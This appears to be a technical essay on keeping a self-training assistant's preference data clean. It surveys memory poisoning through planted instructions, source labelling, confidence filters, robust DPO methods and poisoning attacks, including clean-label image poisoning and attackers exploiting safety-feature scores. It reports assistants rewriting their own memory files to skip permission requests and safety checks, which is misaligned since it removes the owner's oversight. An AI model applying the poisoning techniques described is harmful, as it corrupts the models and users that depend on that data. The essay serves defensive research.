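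Setting that threshold is difficult if the assistant summarises its own summaries. Suppose the first step has a strength of 0.9 and each later step is 30% weaker than the one before. The fourth step then has a strength of 0.31 and the fifth 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3 would keep the label through four rewrites and drop it at the fifth. A lower threshold keeps the label longer but also marks more harmless entries as untrusted.

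In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user made the claim, and in the other it came only from another source. They tested seven sets of instructions for writing memories with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some summaries gave outside claims more authority than their source justified. The remaining combination stored no outside claims.

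Zhan and colleagues then had a model identify which message supplied each memory, and software labelled the memory according to who had written that message. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while the share of legitimate tasks the assistant completed barely changed, from 39.7% to 40.0%. When they instead gave every memory the least trusted label in the conversation, the assistant took neither unauthorised nor legitimate actions.

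This suggests labelling a preference pair by the message that supplied the claim in the chosen answer, not by everything in the conversation. The Sydney pair would then count as coming from the web, because the page supplied the claim. The correction the owner pasted in would still pass, since the software would record only that the owner had sent it. Maloyan and Namiot list the clipboard among the inputs to label, but software on a computer can't detect what the owner copied on a phone.

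### What source filtering costs

Motwani also ran the six models with no attacker. Without the labels enforced, the assistant completed between 89% and 100% of requests correctly without involving the user, depending on the model. Enforcing the labels reduced this to 86% for every model. The figure was the same because Motwani's test required 15 legitimate facts that had arrived only in outside documents, such as a supplier's new bank account. Each fact led to one question or approval the first time an action depended on it, which affected 15 of the 105 requests (14%). The number of interruptions therefore depends on how many outside facts the assistant relies on, not on how often it uses them.

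Showing labels without enforcing them hurt the performance of the more cautious models more. Three of them completed only 70% to 75% of requests without help, because the memory software merged the user's own statements with outside notes on the same subject and gave the result the lower label. The models then asked the user for the same details again. A training pipeline that merges duplicate pairs could lose an owner's honest correction in the same way if somebody in a group chat had said the same thing.

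Motwani cites a much larger loss of legitimate actions from an earlier study with no attacker, *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026). Seven models kept notes on who was allowed to do what in an organisation, and two other models acted on the notes. A filter then deleted any permission unless every source cited for it had the right to grant it. The filter reduced unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but it also reduced legitimate ones from 93.1% to 53.2%.

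The filter did so much damage because it deleted genuine permissions that also cited a colleague. The same rule would discard a preference pair whenever the owner quoted somebody else. Some errors survived the filter because a note can cite the right person and still misstate what that person allowed. In the same study, rebuilding the notes from the full history every three steps worked better. It reduced unauthorised actions from 27.7% to 4.3% without reducing legitimate ones, though the models had to read up to three times as much text. An operator might likewise do better to build preference pairs from the original chat logs than from the assistant's notes.

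In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, a safety study of OpenClaw, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) told the assistant to wait for its owner's approval before changing the files that hold its memory and identity. Across four models, the average share of malicious changes that reached the files fell from 87.0% to 5.0%. But the share of legitimate changes that did so fell from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. This drop probably overstates the permanent loss, because a real owner could have approved many of the legitimate changes later. The test used an instruction in the prompt, not a source filter, so it shows what happens when a model has to guard its own files without reliable labels.

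Karunanidhi's experiments include cases where the truth arrives through an untrusted channel. Aegis selects memories to show the model by summing several scores, including 0.60 times a memory's similarity to the question and 0.15 times its trust level, which is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources. A trusted memory therefore gets a bonus of 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105, which an untrusted one can cancel by being 0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175 more similar to the question. The false memories copied the question's wording, which made them 0.32 more similar, more than enough to cancel the bonus.

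With these weights, source labels made almost no difference. The false memories, 1.2% of the total, reduced the share of correct answers from 85.0% to 30.0%. Adding the labels raised it only to 31.7%. Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, which increased the similarity advantage an attacker needs to 0.54 and raised correct answers to 47.5%. But when he removed the poison and labelled the genuine evidence as untrusted, the same weights reduced correct answers from 85.8% to 4.2%, because the label recorded only where the evidence came from and the true answers never reached the model.

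A channel gate would have the same effect on any fact that people mention only in an excluded chat. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of untrusted memories the model sees instead of ranking them lower, but has not tested this. In training, an operator could limit group-chat pairs to 10% of the dataset and pick them at random. The operator could also ask the owner to approve each group-chat pair, which is closer to Motwani's design. The next table applies these rules to the example of 1,000 pairs, assuming that the owner approves all the honest pairs and one poisoned pair in ten.

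| Rule | Honest pairs kept | Poisoned pairs expected | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 995 | 5 | 0.50% |
| Private chat only | 699 | 1 | 0.14% |
| Group chat limited to 10% | 776 | 2.0 | 0.26% |
| Owner approves each group pair | 995 | 1.4 | 0.14% |

Asking for approval achieves the same poison rate as the strict gate and keeps all the honest pairs, but the owner has to answer 300 questions. If the owner gets careless and approves half of the poisoned pairs, the rate rises to 0.30%. The limit on group pairs takes no effort from the owner, but an attacker could weaken it by flooding the group with false corrections so that they make up more of any random selection.

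### Damage from the owner's own chats

Rules about other people's messages don't help if ordinary conversations with the owner make the assistant worse. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in OpenClaw, using 70 invented 24-turn conversations in which a user asked for everyday help. They also made four versions of each conversation with a single planted instruction, for example in a web page or a tool's output. They then scored the changes to the assistant's stored files, giving higher scores to changes that made it less likely to ask for permission, readier to use powerful tools, or more inclined to skip safety checks.

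| Model | Routine chats | Average of the four versions with a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

The planted instructions made little difference on average. The versions with them also included the whole routine conversation, which evidently caused most of the harmful changes. The score measures what the assistant wrote in its files, not whether it later did anything dangerous.

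The assistant tended to turn a passing request into a permanent rule, and this could happen in preference training too. If the owner tells the assistant to stop asking before it moves a lunch appointment, the resulting pair favours acting without permission. After enough pairs like this, the model might also stop asking before it makes a payment. A channel gate would admit these pairs because they are honest corrections from the owner.

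Xu and colleagues reduced the harm score to nearly zero by having other models review the changes after each conversation and undo the dangerous ones. The reviewers also undid many harmless changes. An operator could have new pairs reviewed the same way before training, but would probably lose some of the owner's useful corrections.

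## Confidence thresholds: which bad pairs they catch and which they miss

A channel gate admits every pair from the owner's private chat, so only a check on the pair itself, such as a confidence threshold, could stop a bad one. But "confidence" could mean at least four things, and Nova's developer hasn't said which one applies.

### Four meanings of confidence

The simplest score estimates whether the user was correcting the assistant at all. A threshold on this score filters out pairs built from messages that weren't corrections, but it keeps pairs built from clearly worded lies. It might also discard an honest but hesitant correction, such as "hm, isn't it Canberra?"

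A score can also come from a judge model that compares the two answers. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) uses a judge's risk scores to select pairs for safety training. It keeps a pair only if the two scores differ by more than a set amount and the chosen answer's risk is below a fixed limit. The limit is meant to exclude pairs that rank a harmful answer above an even more harmful one. The limit also catches label flips, which the score-difference rule misses because it ignores which answer is riskier. A judge that knows Australia's capital would reject the Sydney pair, but it couldn't check a false claim about the owner's dentist.

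Other filters measure whether the label matches the model's existing preference. *P²-DPO* (2026), which trains models that describe images, subtracts the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer from its log-probability for the chosen one. It keeps the central 95% of its 5,733 pairs, where the difference ranges from −0.174 to 0.208. Pairs in which the model strongly favors the rejected answer fall outside this range. This is a serious flaw for a self-improving assistant, because if the assistant gave a high probability to Sydney as Australia's capital, the owner's true correction is the kind of pair the filter would drop.

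*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) filters in the opposite direction. It keeps a pair only if an existing reward model gives the labelled answer less than an 80% chance of being the better one, because the new model has most to learn from such pairs. Developers may therefore drop or keep a pair when a model disagrees with its label, depending on whether they trust the labels or the model more.

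Finally, a developer can ask the model the same question several times and count how often it gives its most common answer. This catches guesses, but a model that wrongly answers Sydney every time still gets a perfect score.

| What the score measures | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The user made a correction | False alarms | Clearly stated lies |
| A judge prefers the chosen answer | Bad rewrites and errors the judge recognises | Errors the judge shares or can't check |
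| The model agrees with the label | Labels that contradict what the model knows | Falsehoods the model already believes |
| Repeated samples agree | Guesses | Mistakes the model makes consistently |

### Where to set the cutoff

A strict cutoff removes more errors but leaves fewer pairs to train on. Kulkarni (2025), in *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models*, measured this trade-off with a model of 3 billion weights that identified attributes such as colour and pattern in shop photographs. The model answered each question seven times, and Kulkarni treated the most common answer as correct. Each answer that differed became the rejected response in a pair, and one of the majority answers became the chosen response. Kulkarni used only questions where the share of majority answers exceeded the cutoff. After DPO training, Kulkarni tested the model on 7,145 attributes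 that people had checked by hand.

| Cutoff | Answers that had to agree | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 of 7 | 83.0% |
| 0.5 | 4 of 7 | 85.7% |
| 0.7 | 5 of 7 | 83.1% |
| 0.8 | 6 of 7 | 82.5% |

Accuracy before this training was 75.1%, so every cutoff helped, and the strictest helped least. One reason is that a question with seven identical answers yields no pair, because there is no differing answer to reject. A question with six matching answers yields one pair, and a question with four yields three. The differences between cutoffs are only a few points and seem to come from single training runs, so 0.5 is not a safe default for other systems, especially those that define confidence differently.

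The cutoff didn't stop the model from reinforcing its own errors. When Kulkarni trained it to imitate the majority answers, with the same cutoff of 0.5, accuracy fell from 78.5% with 1,000 product listings to 66% with 5,000. With DPO, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 85.7% over the same range. Kulkarni suspects that the small model's answers were too similar, so imitation reinforced its early mistakes.

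### Correcting labels instead of dropping pairs

If a developer knows how many labels are wrong, another option is to keep all the pairs and correct the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same probability ε of having been flipped. Their loss is

loss = [ (1 − ε) × L(pair as labelled) − ε × L(pair with label flipped) ] / (1 − 2ε)

where L is the ordinary DPO loss. If ε is 20%, the two losses have weights of 1.33 and −0.33. On average, the subtraction cancels the effect of the flipped labels, and the result equals the loss on clean data. Chowdhury and colleagues found that models trained this way won more comparisons than models trained with ordinary DPO or with label smoothing, which adds a little of the flipped loss instead of subtracting it.

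Robust DPO makes training less sensitive to surprising labels, without identifying which labels are false. When a model has learned a margin of 4 in favour of Canberra, ordinary DPO gives a pair that contradicts this preference 55 times the weight of a pair that agrees with it. With ε at 20%, robust DPO reduces this ratio to 3.7.

Deliberate flips don't fit the assumption of a uniform rate. Someone who flips ten labels in a thousand creates a flip rate of 1% overall but perhaps 100% on the question they care about. With ε set to 1%, robust DPO would give those ten pairs an initial weight of 0.51, slightly more than the 0.50 they would get in ordinary DPO. As Yang and colleagues note, earlier work on robust DPO mainly addresses random noise or shifts in preferences, not flips chosen by an attacker.

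*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes robust DPO for needing a known flip rate and proposes a method that doesn't. The method gives more influence to pairs with a wide margin and less to ambiguous ones. In the paper's example of advice on stress at work, hiking at weekends is barely better than stretching at one's desk, but confiding in friends is clearly better than getting drunk, so the model should learn more from the second comparison. This is sensible for honest disagreements, but a false pair also acquires a wide margin once the model has begun to learn it, and the method would then presumably give that pair more influence.

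### Clean, flipped or tied

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, estimate during training whether each label is clean, flipped or a tie, meaning that neither answer is clearly better. They start from the pair's margin m and compare it with recent margins:

z = (m − recent average) / recent standard deviation

The method then calculates three scores:

- clean: a + z / 0.55
- flipped: b − z / 0.55
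- tie: c − |z| / 1.15

The constants a, b and c represent how common each case is at the start. The softmax formula converts the scores into three weights that add up to one. The "clean" weight trains the model on the label as given, the "flipped" weight trains it on the opposite label, and the "tie" weight discourages a strong preference either way.

A confidence gate decides how far to rely on these weights:

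confidence = [ (largest weight − 1/3) / (2/3) ]^0.8

If all three weights are equal, the confidence is zero and the pair is trained with ordinary DPO. Otherwise, the corrected loss replaces up to 85% of the ordinary loss. For example, if a, b and c are equal and a pair's margin is 1.5 standard deviations below average, the "flipped" weight is 0.98 and the confidence is 0.97. The corrected loss then makes up 83% of the total, so training mostly favors the response labeled as worse.

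This can reverse an honest correction. If several people insisted on Sydney during a round of training and one person then named Canberra, PLC-DPO could use that person's pair to teach Sydney again. An error from before the round wouldn't cause this by itself, because every margin starts the round at zero. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may be misleading when the model and its reference share systematic errors.

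A comparison of PLC-DPO with ordinary DPO covered 57 combinations of dataset, model and test. PLC-DPO's answers won 60.5% of the time on average, and the next-best method's answers won 55.5%. PLC-DPO needed the gate and the initial period of ordinary DPO. On four tests of one small model, its average win rate was 59.0% with them and 48.9% without them, so correcting labels too eagerly was slightly worse than not correcting them at all.

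The method also coped well with random flips. On an 80-question test, it beat a DPO model trained on clean labels 66.9% of the time when 5% of its own labels were flipped, 71.3% at 20%, and 61.9% at 30%. The win rate rose before it fell, so the test is too small for fine distinctions. Ties, where both answers are equally good, are closer to the low-quality pairs that a household produces. When Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the pairs with ties, PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points.

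A home assistant would gain little from this method. Cho and colleagues used 64 pairs in each training step, so one pass through a batch of 50 would not fill the first step, when all the margins are still zero. They note that the method falls back to ordinary DPO on extremely small datasets.

### Learning how much to trust each pair

Qu and colleagues use a small network to assign each pair's loss a weight between 0 and 1. Its inputs are the pair's margin and a measure of how much more probable the two answers together have become since training began.

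Training such a network usually requires some pairs with known correct labels. Qu and colleagues avoid this by translating each prompt into Chinese and back into English, which changes the wording but should preserve the meaning. The network learns weights that make the model prefer the same answer for both versions of the prompt. The threshold τ applies only to this consistency check, which uses a pair if the model assigns one answer a probability of at least τ of being better. Pairs below the threshold are not removed from the training data.

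The experiments compared thresholds of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 on two tasks, with 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels flipped at random. A threshold of 0.60 gave the highest win rate against ordinary DPO in five of the six conditions, and 0.70 gave the highest in the other. The choice made a large difference on summaries with 20% of labels flipped, where the win rate was 54.6% at 0.55, 61.6% at 0.60 and 50.9% at 0.70.

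The learned weights show how far the method reduced the influence of false labels:

| Task | Share of pairs with flipped labels | Their share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 20% | 10% |
| Dialogue | 20% | 15% |
| Dialogue | 40% | 39% |

At its best, the method halved the influence of the flipped labels. On dialogue data with 40% of the labels flipped, it barely distinguished flipped labels from unflipped ones.

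Consistency is also a weak test of truth. A model trained to treat Sydney as Australia's capital will prefer Sydney however the question is worded, so the check would support the false label. The check might work better against a backdoor if translation destroyed the trigger, because the model's preference would then change with the wording. Qu and colleagues tested only random flips.

### Against someone who chooses the pairs

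Random flips are the easiest to catch, because the honest labels on similar questions contradict them. With 20% of labels flipped at random, PLC-DPO scored a flipped pair as more suspicious than an untouched one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cho and colleagues also flipped labels on what they call "hard pairs", a term they don't define. For these, the figure was 59% with 30% of labels flipped, 49% with 20%, and 29% with 5%. At 5%, the average "flipped" weight was 0.07 for the flipped pairs and 0.28 for the rest, so a filter based on it would have removed honest pairs first.

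The model may already have leaned towards the wrong answer on these pairs, so the false labels matched its existing preference. Cho and colleagues treat the figures as a rough diagnostic because the untouched pairs also contain errors. But an attacker is more likely to flip 5% of the labels than 30%, and would choose pairs that look plausible.

Pairs designed as an attack can be harder still to find. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) poisoned the preference pairs used to train image generators and looked for pairs with unusual reward scores. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean pairs, this caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned ones. The paper adds that most robust training methods assume noisy feedback. They may weaken an optimised attack, but the model still learns the preference the attacker wanted.

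A threshold can improve a dataset overall while increasing the proportion of hostile pairs. Suppose that 1,000 pairs consist of 940 good ones, 50 honest mistakes and 10 hostile pairs written to sound plausible, and that a threshold removes 20% of the good pairs, 80% of the mistakes and none of the hostile pairs. The proportion of bad pairs falls from 6% to about 2.6%, but the proportion of hostile pairs rises from 1% to about 1.3%.

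| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good pairs | 940 | 752 |
| Mistaken pairs | 50 | 10 |
| Hostile pairs | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 772 |
| All bad pairs, as a share | 6.0% | 2.6% |
| Hostile pairs, as a share | 1.0% | 1.3% |

The operator would probably see a better model on ordinary tests, because the threshold removes most of the mistakes, but the attack would be no weaker. If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the threshold makes no difference. If it depends on their share of the data, the threshold helps the attacker slightly, because removing the mistakes raises that share.

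The effect could be larger on the question under attack. Suppose all 10 hostile pairs concern one question, and 12 good pairs give the true answer to it. If the threshold happens to remove three of the good pairs, the false answer has a majority of 10 to 9, and according to Qu and colleagues' calculation, the model would learn it.

Raising the cutoff may make matters worse. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) has figures from a different setting, in which models made decisions based on clean or poisoned pages. One model, Jev 1.13, had 1,440 tasks in each condition.

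| Minimum confidence | Clean pages: decisions kept | Clean pages: wrong | Poisoned pages: decisions kept | Poisoned pages: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1,251 | 0.7% | 924 | 75% |
| 0.95 | 1,091 | 0.2% | 484 | 96% |

On the poisoned pages, the stricter threshold discarded about nine in ten of the right decisions but only a third of the wrong ones. Tuning the threshold on clean pages would have made the stricter setting look safer. The size of the effect varied between models and kinds of poison. None of these decisions became training data.

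Yang and colleagues use Trim-K, which removes the pairs that could do the most damage if flipped, regardless of how plausible they look.

### Poison in pairs with correct labels

In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) used only correctly labeled pairs to poison models that answer questions about images. In one pair, the prompt is a photograph of Joe Biden with the question "Who is this person?" The chosen answer names Biden and the rejected answer names Donald Trump. The poison is a slight alteration to the photograph that changes each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. After training on such pairs, the model identifies Trump as Biden, even in unaltered photographs.

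The attack works because a pair's image and answers both affect the direction in which it moves the model's weights. Jian and Yang first calculate the direction that would make the model misidentify Trump. They then adjust the pixels of the Biden photograph 200 times so that the correct pair moves the weights as close to that direction as possible. They select the pairs with the strongest predicted effect.

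The baseline is an existing attack that flips the labels on unaltered images. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, gave the attacker's answer to new images.

| False answer | Poison rate | Altered images, correct labels | Unaltered images, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump is Biden | 2% | 79.8% | 83.8% |
| A red car is blue | 5% | 66.5% | 64.0% |
| A red traffic light is green | 2% | 98.0% | 98.5% |

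A poison rate of 2% meant adding about 246 pairs to 12,283 clean ones. The attack with correct labels worked about as well as the one with false labels. Random changes to the pixels succeeded at most 2.5% of the time, so the result depended on the calculated changes. The poisoned models still answered correctly about real photographs of Biden, blue cars and green lights 86% to 98% of the time.

These pairs would probably pass a threshold on any of the four kinds of confidence score, because a judge would see Biden with the right name and the pair would already match the model's own prediction. Jian and Yang didn't test confidence thresholds, but they tried three filters for unusual images. Removing the most unusual 5% of images caught at most 4.9% of the poison, which is no better than removing images at random. Compressing the images as JPEGs largely stopped the attack on car colours but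 not the other two attacks.

The attacker needs the weights of the model that the victim will train, which are public for open models. Images prepared for Qwen3-VL-2B were less effective on three other models, where the pixel changes raised the success rate by 12 to 58.5 percentage points. An assistant that trains only on text isn't exposed to this attack. If an assistant also trains on images, a channel gate could block pictures from strangers, but it would miss a poisoned picture that the owner had downloaded and shared in the private chat.

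### Searching for a particular kind of harm

A filter can also search for one kind of harm, regardless of how doubtful a pair looks. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal activity using a few active features from a large set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as refusing a harmful request.

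They trained a reward model on about 102,000 pairs about safety and used an autoencoder to break its activity down into 16,384 features. Next, they looked for features that were much more active in chosen answers than in rejected ones, or the reverse. GPT-4o rated how relevant the strongest of these were to safety, and 32 received the top rating. The score of a pair is

score = safety(chosen) − safety(rejected)

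where the safety of an answer is the activity of its safe features minus that of its unsafe features, divided by the answer's length. A low score means that the chosen answer looks less safe than the rejected one.

Shi and colleagues then removed the lowest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models on the rest. Removing 4% worked best, raising accuracy on a safety test from 92.3% to 94.2% for a model with 1 billion weights and from 94.9% to 96.5% for one with 3 billion. Removing a random 4% of pairs gave 93.0% and 94.3%. The gains were slightly smaller when they removed the lowest-scoring 10%, probably because the filter also discarded useful pairs.

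These were errors already in the data, not planted poison, and the experiments trained reward models rather than assistants with DPO. The filter also detects only the kind of harm it has features for, so a false answer about Australia's capital would pass because it is not unsafe.

Attackers can use the same scores. When Shi and colleagues flipped the labels of the 0.5% of pairs with the highest scores, the smaller model's safety accuracy fell from 92.3% to 83.1%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat hardly changed. Flipping the labels of a random 0.5% of pairs did no harm.

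Flipping a label reverses the sign of the pair's score, so the pairs an attacker would most like to flip would become the lowest-scoring ones, which the filter removes first. This assumes the operator identified the safety features from data the attacker hadn't touched. Shi and colleagues tested the attack and the filter separately, not against each other.
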